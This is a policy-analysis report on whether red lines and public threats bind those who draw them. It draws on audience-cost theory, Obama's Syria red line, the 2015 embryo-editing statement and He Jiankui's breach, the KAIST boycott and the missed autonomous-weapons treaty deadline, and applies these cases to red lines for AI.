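Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, saw a contradiction in Trachtenberg's argument. Trachtenberg held that leaders avoid clear public threats because they don't want public opinion to constrain them, and that opponents ignore such threats when leaders make them. If clear threats do constrain leaders, opponents would be foolish to ignore them, and if they don't, leaders have no reason to avoid them. Slantchev thinks leaders' avoidance of clear threats suggests that audience costs are real.

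Snyder and Borghard also say that leaders avoid clear threats, but this objection applies less to their explanation. Leaders have other reasons to stay vague, since an ultimatum can provoke the other side or start a war before anyone has learned how determined it is. We would expect leaders to avoid clear threats under either explanation, so the fact that they do can't show which is right.

Slantchev also drew on a case of Trachtenberg's that is awkward for Snyder and Borghard. In 1911 the German foreign minister, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, made threats over Morocco that aroused nationalist feeling at home. The government then settled for what Germans saw as a humiliating defeat and suffered heavy political damage. If a threat can make the public hawkish, evidence that the public was hawkish when the leader backed down doesn't show that his threat was irrelevant. It therefore matters a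 great deal whether the polls were taken before the threat. Snyder and Borghard have good polls from before Carter's threat and Eden's, but for India in 1959 they have to rely on historians.

Gartzke and Lupu, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, doubt that archives can answer the question. A leader who makes a threat in order to tie his hands is unlikely to write that down, because if the public found out, it might not punish him for backing down. He might also act on instinct, with no theory in mind. They add that looking for audience costs in the crises where they are most likely to appear tests how often the mechanism matters, but can't show that leaders are unable to use it. Still, they concede that a theory so hard to test is suspect. They think its weakest part is the assumption that the public knows enough about a crisis to notice a broken threat.

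### Whether democracies' threats work better

If elected leaders face larger audience costs, their threats should succeed more often, and for years quantitative studies seemed to show that they did. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, Downes and Sechser (2012) re-examined the two data sets behind most of this work and found that they contain few successful threats by democracies, and few threats of any kind. The data sets record disputes, and a country can win a dispute without threatening anyone. In a collection of explicit coercive threats, Downes and Sechser found that democracies' threats succeeded no more often than those of other countries.

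This undermines Fearon's claim about democracies more than the idea of audience costs. Slantchev points out that Fearon's formal model does not imply that democracies have larger audience costs, and that Fearon offered this only as a working hypothesis. If some dictators also face domestic groups able to punish them, as Weeks argues, democracies and dictatorships could do equally well even though audience costs are real.

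Crisman‐Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, used data on conflict between countries to estimate the effect of audience costs. They found that when a country has higher audience costs, others are less likely to start disputes with it because they expect it to stand firm. They also found that higher audience costs everywhere would, on balance, make the world more peaceful. Their result depends on a model of how governments choose, and it shows that the theory can fit the pattern of disputes, which is different from finding a leader whom voters punished.

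### Olmert after 2006

The political scientist Albert Wolf thinks he has found a punished bluff. Writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, he points to Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister when the Lebanese militia Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers in July 2006. Olmert publicly promised to fight until Hezbollah released the soldiers, disarmed and left southern Lebanon. The war ended after 34 days with none of this achieved. His approval was nearly 80% in the first weeks and halved after the ceasefire, according to *Olmert Beset by a Mission Not Accomplished* in the Los Angeles Times.

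The fall is real, but the broken threat probably did not cause it. Olmert went to war, so Israelis could judge him on the fighting itself. Snyder and Borghard leave out wars on this scale because a leader who stops after heavy fighting may have learned that he can't win. The 80% was also a wartime peak. Israelis already considered the government weak before the war, according to *Israeli Public Opinion and the Second Lebanon War* (2017), from the Israeli think tank INSS.

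The war did not quickly remove Olmert from office either. He widened his coalition, though Makovsky judged in a Council on Foreign Relations interview with Gwertzman that the war had ended his plan to withdraw from parts of the West Bank. The official inquiry into the war found grave mistakes but did not explicitly recommend that he resign, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Real World* (2008) noted. He announced his resignation later in 2008, amid corruption investigations.

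Wolf calls the audience costs "limited", although he also writes that they played a critical role in Olmert's downfall. "Limited" fits the evidence better. Olmert's ambitious public aims probably made the failure more obvious, which may have caused some of the anger. Nobody can say how much without knowing how Israelis would have judged the same war if he had promised less.

### Obama's red line in Syria

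In 2013, two years after Snyder and Borghard published, another president, Barack Obama, appeared to back down in public. On 20 August 2012, a reporter had asked him whether he might use the military to secure Syria's chemical weapons. Obama said that a red line would be seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that this would change his calculus. He spoke of enormous consequences but did not say what they would be.

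Obama had the means to enforce his red line. In June 2013 the White House announced that Syria's government had used chemical weapons on a small scale, and promised the rebels more military support in response. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The American government put the dead at 1,429, though other counts were much lower. The attack breached the red line by any reading of Obama's words.

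The British House of Commons voted against joining a strike on 29 August. Two days later Obama said he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress, where he looked likely to lose. On 9 September his secretary of state, John Kerry, remarked that Syria could avoid an attack by giving up its chemical weapons. Russia took up the idea, and within a week it had agreed on a plan with the United States. Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons, and by June 2014 the last of its roughly 1,300 declared tonnes had left the country.

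American opinion followed the pattern Snyder and Borghard describe. In early September the Pew Research Center found that 63% of Americans opposed air strikes and 28% favoured them. In mid-September about two thirds approved of Obama's decision to hold off and try diplomacy. His overall approval stayed in the mid-forties. More people disapproved than approved of his handling of Syria, but most had opposed a strike, so their discontent isn't evidence that they were punishing him for failing to launch one. This is the closest case since Suez of a dovish public watching its leader retreat, and in both cases the public preferred that he did.

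Syria is an ambiguous example of a bluff, however. Obama's defenders say that the threat of force got Syria to hand over an arsenal that air strikes could not have destroyed. If they are right, the threat partly worked and voters had less reason to punish him. His critics answer that Syria kept some of its weapons and that its government survived.

Obama tried to shift responsibility for the red line. On 4 September, in Stockholm, he said that the world had set it by banning chemical weapons, and that the credibility at stake was that of the international community and Congress, not his own. Few people accepted this. Two of his former defence secretaries, Leon Panetta and Chuck Hagel, later said that the episode had damaged American credibility, and commentators still cite it as the standard example of an empty threat. Obama had never said what he would do if the line was crossed, but this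 vagueness didn't protect him, because "red line" was a memorable phrase and Ghouta was an unmistakable breach.

The effect of Obama's retreat on foreign governments is harder to judge. Daryl Press studied crises from the 1930s to the Cold War in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) and found that leaders judged a threat by the other side's power and interests at the time and paid little attention to whether it had kept its word before. If he is right, the retreat did the United States little harm. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found the opposite in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015): countries that had backed down in earlier disputes were more likely to face new challenges. They argue that studies like Press's miss this because they look only at crises that have already begun, when both sides have already taken reputation into account.

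Neither study shows that Obama's failure to enforce his red line in Syria led Russia to seize Crimea in early 2014, though critics often make that claim. Ukraine's president had just fled, and Russia already had a naval base and troops on the peninsula, so it had ample reason and opportunity to act regardless of Syria.

### Whether the ban on chemical weapons weakened

Obama's red line was one government's threat, while the ban on chemical weapons has roots in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, and most countries have joined the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. People can keep believing in a rule like this even when a president fails to enforce it.

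By early 2019 the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin, had counted at least 336 chemical attacks in the Syrian war, nearly all by the government and around 90% after Ghouta. Many of the later attacks used chlorine, which has ordinary industrial uses and is harder to ban or trace than sarin.

The 90% figure does not show that the unpunished breach encouraged more attacks. The first confirmed attack was in December 2012, only eight months before Ghouta, and the count runs for more than five years afterwards, so even at a steady rate nearly 90% would have come after Ghouta. The figures suggest that neither Obama's retreat nor the disarmament deal changed the frequency of attacks very much, although no later attack killed as many people as Ghouta did.

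Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. Assassins killed the half-brother of North Korea's leader with the nerve agent VX in 2017, and Britain blamed Russia for poisoning a former spy with another nerve agent in 2018. The United States accused Russia in 2024 of using the choking agent chloropicrin in Ukraine. But the accused governments all denied responsibility, and hardly anyone argued that chemical weapons were acceptable. In 2021 the treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any country. In 2023 the United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, the last of the stockpiles that members had declared.

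The United States did eventually punish Syria for using chemical weapons, but under a president who had not drawn the red line. Donald Trump had urged Obama in 2013 not to attack Syria. After a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, he fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base, and a year later he joined Britain and France in further strikes. Trump had made no promise that he had to keep, so an audience cost can't explain his decision.

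The ban on chemical weapons failed to restrain Syria's government, and a few other governments seem to have broken it quietly, but people still judged governments by it. The ban had a treaty, inspectors and nearly a century of history behind it, and red lines for AI have none of these. Its survival is therefore weak evidence on the disputed question of whether ignored AI red lines weaken later ones.

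### Predictions for issuers without force

Snyder and Borghard wrote about governments with armies. Their four reasons still yield predictions about red lines drawn by scientists, campaign groups and summits, though some of them change when whoever drew the line has no force to use.

A vaguely worded red line should let everyone avoid responsibility for a breach. The developer can say that its system did something slightly different from what the line forbids, officials can say that the developer's new safeguards have made a penalty unnecessary, and the issuers can say that the real breach is still to come. Presidents stay vague to keep their options open, whereas a group of scientists is more likely to be vague because its members could not agree on anything more precise. Obama's experience suggests that a vague trigger matters more than a vague consequence. Issuers without force can seldom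 name a consequence, so the wording of the trigger is more important for them. If they word it badly, most arguments after an alleged breach will be about definitions, and nobody will get to the question of who should bear the consequences.

When an AI red line is crossed, the public will probably judge the harm and mostly ignore the broken commitment. Few people will care that a panel of experts had forbidden something if nothing visibly bad happens. If people are hurt, the public will blame the company and the government whether or not anyone had drawn a line. The line might still make officials look worse, because it would prove that they had been warned. When Senator Richard Russell pressed Kennedy to invade Cuba, he argued that the Soviets could not claim to be surprised after so many warnings. A legislator could say the same of a minister who had ignored scientists.

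A small penalty for inconsistency might remain. Nomikos and Sambanis asked some of their American respondents about foreign leaders, and the respondents disapproved when those leaders backed down from a threat, even though America's reputation was not involved. If people dislike empty threats from anyone, a scientist who announces a boycott and then drops it could lose some respect. But these respondents, like Tomz's, had just read about the threat, and most of the public will never have heard of the boycott.

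The point about national honour mainly shows how hard it would be to measure a red line's effect. The British felt humiliated over the canal weeks before Eden's ultimatum, and many people will fear or resent AI companies before anyone declares a red line. If a government loses support after an AI accident, that won't show the red line had any effect. A researcher would need polls from before the declaration, or a comparison with a similar accident where nobody had drawn a red line.

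Developers, like Nasser, will probably pay attention to whether the enforcer has support at home and ignore how embarrassed the issuer would be. As Snyder and Borghard describe it, Schultz's theory is that democratic threats are believable when the opposition party backs them. Likewise, a red line that both the governing party and its rivals endorse should give a company some reason to expect a penalty, much more than a longer list of eminent signatories would.

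The selection effect should be weaker for groups that cannot enforce their red lines. A president who expects heavy punishment for an empty threat avoids making one, but a campaign group that expects almost none can declare as many red lines as it likes, including ones it has no hope of defending. These red lines should therefore fail visibly and often. A count of failures will make them look worse than government threats, because governments drop many of their weakest threats before announcing them.

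Snyder and Borghard's test can be adapted to AI red lines. They looked for a public that had never wanted force but still punished a leader for not using it. The equivalent would be to look for people who never wanted the limit on AI but think less of the scientists for failing to act when a company crossed it.

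## The 2015 scientists' line on editing human embryos, and its breach in 2018

The closest precedent for a scientists' red line on AI comes from biology. In December 2015 a committee of mostly scientists declared that nobody should yet make a baby from a gene-edited embryo, but it had no power to stop anyone who tried. In November 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced that he had done it, and a year later a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

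Gene editing alters DNA at a chosen point, usually with a tool called CRISPR. When doctors edit a patient's blood cells, the patient's children don't inherit the change. A child who grows from an edited embryo can pass the change on, so a mistake could stay in a family for generations. Biologists call the editing of embryos, eggs or sperm "germline editing", and usually "heritable editing" when the aim is a pregnancy.

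### What the committee wrote

Science academies from the United States, Britain and China hosted the International Summit on Human Gene Editing in Washington. Its 12-member organising committee, chaired by the biologist David Baltimore, set out its conclusions in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015). The committee wrote that going ahead with germline editing in patients would be "irresponsible" until scientists had resolved the relevant questions of safety and efficacy, after weighing risks, benefits and alternatives, and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". Regulators would also have to oversee any use. The committee judged that no proposed use yet met these criteria. Laboratory research on embryos could go on, provided nobody used the edited cells to start a pregnancy.

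This was a judgement about how responsible scientists behave, and the committee announced no penalty for those who ignored it, such as a boycott, loss of funding or refusal to publish. It came closest to a demand when it urged the international community to agree on norms and harmonise regulation, but in the same passage it accepted each nation's authority to regulate within its own borders.

The line was easy to recognise, since a pregnancy either happens or doesn't, but it was much less clear who would decide that the safety questions were resolved, or how anyone would know that society agreed. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American watchdog group, called the outcome "inconclusive" in *Human gene editing is a social and political matter*. A UNESCO bioethics committee had gone further the same year by recommending a moratorium.

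Expert advice then became more permissive. In 2017 the American academies published a report on the circumstances in which doctors might one day use heritable editing against serious disease. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a 2018 review, cites the German Ethics Council's observation that opinion had moved from "impermissible as long as" the risks are undetermined to "permissible if" they are determined. The two positions are logically nearly the same, but the second reads more like a set of instructions.

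### He Jiankui's experiment

On 25 November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, He Jiankui of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Their father had HIV, and the edit was meant to disable CCR5, a gene that the virus uses to enter cells. According to *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*, specialists immediately responded that existing techniques already stop fathers from passing HIV to their children.

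He Jiankui had published his own ethical principles for embryo editing, and he maintained that his work met the criteria in the 2017 report, which included a serious condition and the absence of a reasonable alternative. *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* concludes that he broke some of his own principles and violated the 2015 text. He had disclosed too little about his animal experiments and about edits in the wrong places. There could be no broad societal consensus because the public did not know about the experiment.

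The organisers' first response was cautious. Their Monday statement, printed by Sina (2018), mentions the criteria in the 2017 report. Chen (2018), in *Experts question whether gene-editing experiment followed clinical protocols*, reported that it remained to be seen whether the experiment conformed to existing guidance. So the man who crossed the line could appeal to its permissive version, at least for a few days.

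On the Thursday, after He Jiankui had spoken at the summit, the organisers responded in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018). They called his claim "deeply disturbing" and asked for an independent assessment of it. Even if the edits proved real, they wrote, the procedure was irresponsible and broke international norms. They cited its weak medical justification, poor study design, failure to protect the research subjects and secrecy. They also repeated that any clinical use was irresponsible for now.

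In the same statement, issued the week He Jiankui's editing of human embryos became public, they said it was time to define "a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" toward clinical trials, meaning the steps from laboratory to patient. The trade publication BioCentury headlined its report *Summit committee issues call to define path to clinical germline editing* (2018).

### The sentence and the new laws

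Health officials in Guangdong province investigated quickly and found that He Jiankui had raised his own funds, forged ethical review documents, misled patients about the risks and broken a 15-year-old rule against using research embryos for reproduction, according to the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity. He Jiankui pleaded guilty, according to China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019). On 30 December 2019 a district court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, as Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) reported. By then there were three edited children. MIT Technology Review reported that he also received a lifetime ban from reproductive medicine. Two colleagues received lesser sentences.

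He Jiankui was convicted of practising medicine without a licence. Zou, Li and Tao (2025) explain in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* that a 2003 government guideline forbade what he did but attached no specific charge or sentence. The bioethicists Ruipeng Lei and Renzong Qiu found it "ridiculous" that a scandal over heritable editing had been reduced to a case of unlicensed practice. They point out in the Hastings Center's *Chinese Bioethicists* that none of the other wrongs the court listed was a crime in China. If He had held a medical licence, prosecutors would have needed a different charge.

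Chinese legislators closed the gap in 2020. They added an article on research involving human genes and embryos to the Civil Code in May, and in December they made it a crime to implant an edited embryo in a person or an animal, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases.

### Whether the scientists' line caused the punishment

He Jiankui crossed the committee's line and went to prison, but not necessarily because he crossed it. The Chinese rule he broke was 12 years older than the summit. According to Xinhua, as quoted in DW's *China jails scientists for gene-edited babies* (2019), the court said the defendants had "deliberately violated national regulations" and "crossed the bottom line of ethics". The "bottom line of ethics" could include international norms, but the published account does not mention the 2015 statement. Lei and Qiu complain that the public knew the verdict only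 through Xinhua, so the court may have had unpublished reasons.

In *2020 再看基因編輯嬰兒*, a column looking back at the case, the Hong Kong bioethicist 區 (2020) attributes the government's quick response to concern for the country's reputation. That reputation was already delicate after a 2015 experiment in which a team at Sun Yat-sen University edited embryos that could not have developed into babies. Zou and colleagues write that many foreigners concluded from the work that Chinese rules were too lenient.

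This motive gives the scientists a possible indirect role. Foreign outrage threatened the country's reputation, and the 2018 summit brought several hundred experts and many reporters to Hong Kong, next to Shenzhen, in the week of the announcement. Chinese officials could also hardly claim that the standard was a foreign invention, because the Chinese Academy of Sciences had co-hosted the 2015 summit, two of its scientists sat on the committee, and its president joined in thanking the committee for its statement, as the Royal Society's *International Gene Editing Summit* (2015) records.

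But the outrage didn't depend on the 2015 text. The committee had noted that many nations already banned germline modification. If it had never met, He Jiankui would still have experimented on children for a weak medical reason and forged his ethics papers, and journalists and scientists would still have condemned him. The summit most likely contributed to his prison sentence by drawing a little more attention to the scandal and making it spread a little faster.

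There is better evidence that the 2015 statement influenced what China wrote later. In July 2024 an official ethics committee published a guideline on human genome editing research from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, *人类基因组编辑研究伦理指引*. The guideline calls clinical research on germline editing irresponsible and says it is not allowed. Its list of concerns closely follows the 2015 list, including the point that altered genes would be hard to remove and would not stay within one community or country. It sets the same conditions for proceeding, including broad societal consensus. Its references include the 2017 American report and a 2021 framework from the World Health Organization (WHO), but not the 2015 statement, so the wording may have come second-hand. In *Ethical Guideline for Human Genome Editing Research Issued*, a state newspaper article, Wang (2024) interviewed Zhai Xiaomei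 about the guideline. Zhai had been on the organising committee in Hong Kong.

A Russian case also suggests that regulators, rather than the summit's opinion, held scientists back. The biologist Denis Rebrikov said after 2018 that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, and that parents rather than scientists should decide. Zou and colleagues report that he has not gone ahead because the Russian authorities have not approved it.

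### What the organisers paid

The organisers had never threatened anyone, but their critics had understood the 2015 judgement about conduct as a promise that scientists would police one another. In the Center for Genetics and Society's *Civil society statement to the organizers of the Second International Summit* (2018), the signatories wrote that the 2015 text had been "intended to reassure civil society that the scientific community could regulate itself". Baltimore more or less accepted the charge. Wang, Chen and Li (2018) reported from Hong Kong that he called the case a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community and blamed it on a lack of transparency.

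Professional bodies often declare limits partly to persuade governments that outside regulation is unnecessary. When that is their aim, a breach counts against them even though they never said they would punish it. This complicates the idea that an issuer who makes no threat can't be inconsistent.

The breach appears to have done little damage to the standing of the scientists who drew the line, though no poll measured this. The academies kept convening commissions and summits, and governments kept citing them. Robin Lovell-Badge, who had served on the committees for the first two summits, chaired the third. He Jiankui and his colleagues bore the formal penalties, and the Chinese government had to answer for a rule that carried no criminal sentence.

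Some members of the 2015 committee decided that its wording had been too weak. In March 2019, Eric Lander and three others from the committee joined CRISPR pioneers, including Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, in calling for a moratorium in the journal *Nature*. They wanted governments to declare publicly that they would not permit heritable editing for a fixed period. That would have moved the commitment from scientists to governments, which could enforce it and would be breaking a public promise if they allowed such editing during that period.

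Governments did not agree to a moratorium. An international commission convened by the US national academies and the Royal Society published 11 recommendations in 2020, and an 18-member WHO panel published a governance framework in 2021, but governments were not bound to follow either.

### How the line has changed

The third summit met in London in March 2023. Its organisers wrote in the Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023) that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". They had kept the line after the breach, but the conditions for lifting it had changed.

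| Text | Verdict on clinical use | Conditions for going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 summit | Irresponsible | Safety and efficacy resolved, broad societal consensus, regulatory oversight |
| 2018 summit | Irresponsible at this time | Risks addressed, independent oversight, compelling medical need, no reasonable alternative, long-term follow-up, attention to societal effects |
| 2023 summit | Unacceptable at this time | Reasonable standards of safety and efficacy, legal sanction, rigorous oversight |
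| China's 2024 guideline | Irresponsible and not allowed | Safety and efficacy resolved, broad societal consensus, strict evaluation and oversight |

The scientists' later lists of conditions omit societal consensus. The 2023 organisers said that public debate was unfinished, but their minimum conditions require only that the law allow the procedure, which a single parliament can arrange. On this point the Chinese guideline is now stricter than the scientists' statement.

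The German Ethics Council had noticed the line loosening before He Jiankui's announcement, so his announcement did not start it. A line conditional on safety should move when the evidence on safety changes, and the editing tools have also improved. Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, describes two studies that used base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA, to edit embryos far more precisely than before.

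### Companies in 2025 and 2026

Start-ups are now working towards the 2015 committee's conditions. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive as companies that considered embryo editing for pregnancies in 2025. Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started Origin Genomics. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), she says Origin is testing its editors on cells taken from donated embryos. She hopes the data will persuade Congress to lift its ban on the Food and Drug Administration considering trials with edited embryos. The 2015 committee expressly allowed such laboratory work, so Origin has not crossed the line.

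The scientists did not cause the American ban either. Congress first passed it in the month of the 2015 summit, but members of the House had drafted it that summer, and Congress has to keep renewing it. In May 2025 three professional and industry bodies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium, so part of the neighbouring industry wants to keep the limit the scientists set.

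Lovell-Badge told NPR he fears that Origin is moving too fast and could make a mistake that sets the field back. Alta Charo, a lawyer who was also on the 2018 committee, worries about "genome-editing tourism", in which clinics open wherever the rules are loose. A 2020 survey of 96 countries, which Zou and colleagues cite, found none that allowed heritable editing and 70 with clear policies against it. South Africa's health department has since published guidelines that Zou and colleagues consider more encouraging than those of other countries. A clinic that opened with a government's approval would satisfy the legal condition in the 2023 statement, and scientists who objected would have to argue about its safety and oversight without legal backing.

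## Autonomous weapons: a boycott scientists could carry out and a treaty deadline they could not

In April 2018, seven months before He Jiankui's announcement, a group of AI researchers threatened to boycott a Korean university over autonomous weapons, which pick out and attack targets based on sensor readings, without a person deciding on each attack. The university answered within hours. The researchers could impose this penalty themselves, whereas the committee that judged embryo editing irresponsible in 2015 had attached no penalty to its judgement. In October 2023 the heads of the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked governments to agree on a treaty about autonomous weapons by 2026, but that year is ending without one.

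### The boycott of KAIST

On 20 February 2018, KAIST, South Korea's leading research university, opened a research centre for defence and AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. Korean media reported that the centre would write software for missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of the year, according to Fortune (2018). Discover's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project* reports that Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, waited two weeks and then proposed a boycott.

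Walsh, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST*, wrote that they had asked for assurances and received none, so they would boycott the whole university until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". Until then, they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to any research project involving it. The published list has 57 names from about 30 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Cuthbertson (2018), in *Artificial intelligence researchers boycott South Korean university*, also counted 57, though the researchers gave the number as 56 in their closing statement.

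They planned to release the letter on 4 April, and KAIST responded within hours, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*. Its president, Sung-Chul Shin, said the university had no intention of developing killer robots. He promised it would do no research "counter to human dignity", including research on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Walsh called this a success but told reporters he had to consult the other signatories before ending the boycott (Taipei Times, 2018). By 9 April, less than a week after the boycott began, they had agreed to end it, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off* (2018).

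If KAIST had never planned to build autonomous weapons, as it insisted, it gave up nothing by promising not to. The centre would still work on command and control, navigation for large undersea vehicles, aircraft training, and software that tracks and recognises objects. Autonomous weapons also need object recognition, and the researchers had no right to inspect the centre. But they had a public promise from a named person, and they could resume the boycott if he broke it.

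The boycott did not change South Korea's policy. Walsh hoped it would "add urgency" to UN talks on autonomous weapons that were about to resume, according to the Future of Life Institute (2018), an American group that campaigns on AI risk. That November, South Korea was one of five countries that said they could not support negotiating a new treaty (Future of Life Institute, 2018).

### Why KAIST had reason to believe them

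The researchers announced the boycott and the condition for ending it in the same letter, rather than promising to act if KAIST crossed a line. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling called this kind of pressure compellence, in which the issuer starts the punishment and stops when the target complies. The researchers had little room to bluff, because they had only to keep refusing invitations.

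The signatories also gave up little by refusing, since each lost contact with one university and could still work with hundreds of others. Those who didn't want to work near a weapons laboratory anyway were, in Schelling's terms, only giving a warning. But the boycott also covered KAIST's other departments, which most of them presumably had no wish to avoid, and to that extent it was a threat.

The boycott could have seriously harmed KAIST. According to Walsh and colleagues, the university had 60 professors working on AI, so the boycott removed nearly one prominent foreign colleague for each of them. A research university depends on visits, joint papers and its reputation among such people. KAIST had only one new centre to weigh against this loss, and the centre could continue most of its work after giving the assurance.

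### The treaty deadline

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric called on world leaders to start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026" (UN News, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). They said clear international red lines would benefit all states. Unlike scientists who could boycott, they had nothing of that kind to withhold, and they named no consequence for governments that missed the date, which makes their call a demand in this report's terms.

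Governments responded with votes at the UN General Assembly. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5. The full Assembly adopted it in December by 152 to 4, and a second resolution a year later by 166 to 3. In October 2026, 163 states on the committee backed a call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

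The majority was about the same size in both committee votes, but the states asked only for a report on governments' views in 2023 and were asking for negotiations by 2026. The United States had voted for the 2023 resolution. The countries building the weapons were therefore moving away from the red line as other states asked for more.

General Assembly resolutions on such matters are not binding. The negotiations were to take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

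They met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for the review conference they hold every five years. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but the official outcome matches the end of his account.

Early in the week a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday the term "framework protocol" appeared, though nobody seemed to know what it meant. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still said that states would negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected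 to both the reference to negotiating and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three the draft no longer included prohibitions and restrictions, and it said states would "elaborate" the instrument instead of negotiating it.

The members gave a group of government experts two years to develop the instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). She has a point, since the experts' previous report had only set out "elements for an instrument" (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). But Guterres and Spoljaric had asked for a finished treaty. Later coverage in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on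 AI killer robots* (2026), makes the failure look smaller by giving 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations. Governments missed that deadline too.

### Who got the blame

Nearly all the blame fell on governments. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) also names Israel as an opponent of quick, binding rules. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, diplomats said that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the American delegates looked for a text everybody could accept. The summary lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, though Russia's open obstruction may have spared those six some criticism.

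Nobody quoted in these accounts blamed Guterres or Spoljaric for setting a date they could not enforce, as one would expect after an unanswered demand. Guterres is also leaving office at the end of the year, so he has little left to lose.

The governments that were blamed also seem to have faced few consequences. Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel responsible for the failure of the 2021 review conference. Three of the four voted against the 2026 resolution. There is no sign that voters in any of these countries punished their government over the talks, and none of the four had promised to accept a treaty.

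The convention itself lost some credibility. Pakistan's delegation had said on the Tuesday that the decision would make or break it. In *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the Future of Life Institute wrote that campaigners must take the issue elsewhere. Campaigners have threatened this before. In November 2018 the institute expected concerned states to consider other avenues, and Human Rights Watch called for a different avenue in 2021. Campaigners can't carry out this threat without governments, which have since debated the matter in the General Assembly but have not started treaty negotiations there.

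When talks on cluster munitions stalled under the same convention, a group of states negotiated a ban outside it and adopted the treaty in 2008. South Korea did not join, and Hanwha kept producing the munitions. But Norway excluded Hanwha from its state pension fund because of them, as Walsh and colleagues noted in their letter. So a treaty that the main producing countries reject can still cost a company investment, though in this case not enough to make Hanwha stop.

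Whether anyone has crossed the underlying line is a separate question from the missed deadline. In August 2026 Guterres and Spoljaric warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", which they described as machines autonomously targeting humans (The Irish Times, 2026). Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, said in November that killer robots were already here. Mother Jones reports that software takes control of many drones in Ukraine for the last 500 metres of an attack. If a soldier has already chosen the target, this is arguably not autonomous targeting. A drone that loses its target and picks another on its own would be a much clearer breach, but it is hard for anyone outside the army concerned to know when that happens.

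### What people without power can stake

Governments have the same difficulty judging one another's intentions about AI. In *Decoding Intentions*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) argue that governments and companies can make their intentions more believable through costly signals, which are statements or actions that the sender loses something by going back on. They add two kinds of signal, which the political scientist Kai Quek had distinguished, to Fearon's tying hands and sinking costs.

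| Signal | When the sender pays | Example from a government | Possible example from a researcher or campaign group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if she breaks her word | A public ultimatum | Announcing that she will resign if her employer crosses a line |
| Sunk cost | At the start, whatever happens later | Mobilising troops | Giving up company shares in order to speak freely |
| Instalment cost | Bit by bit, whatever happens later | Keeping a garrison abroad | Turning down military funding every year |
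| Reducible cost | At the start, but she recovers some of it by following through | Building shelters that are useful in a war | Building a test laboratory that pays off only if the group publishes its verdicts |

Imbrie and his co-authors also apply the scheme to companies. Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and so gave up early revenue. They count this as an instalment cost, and as better evidence of Anthropic's caution than a statement would have been.

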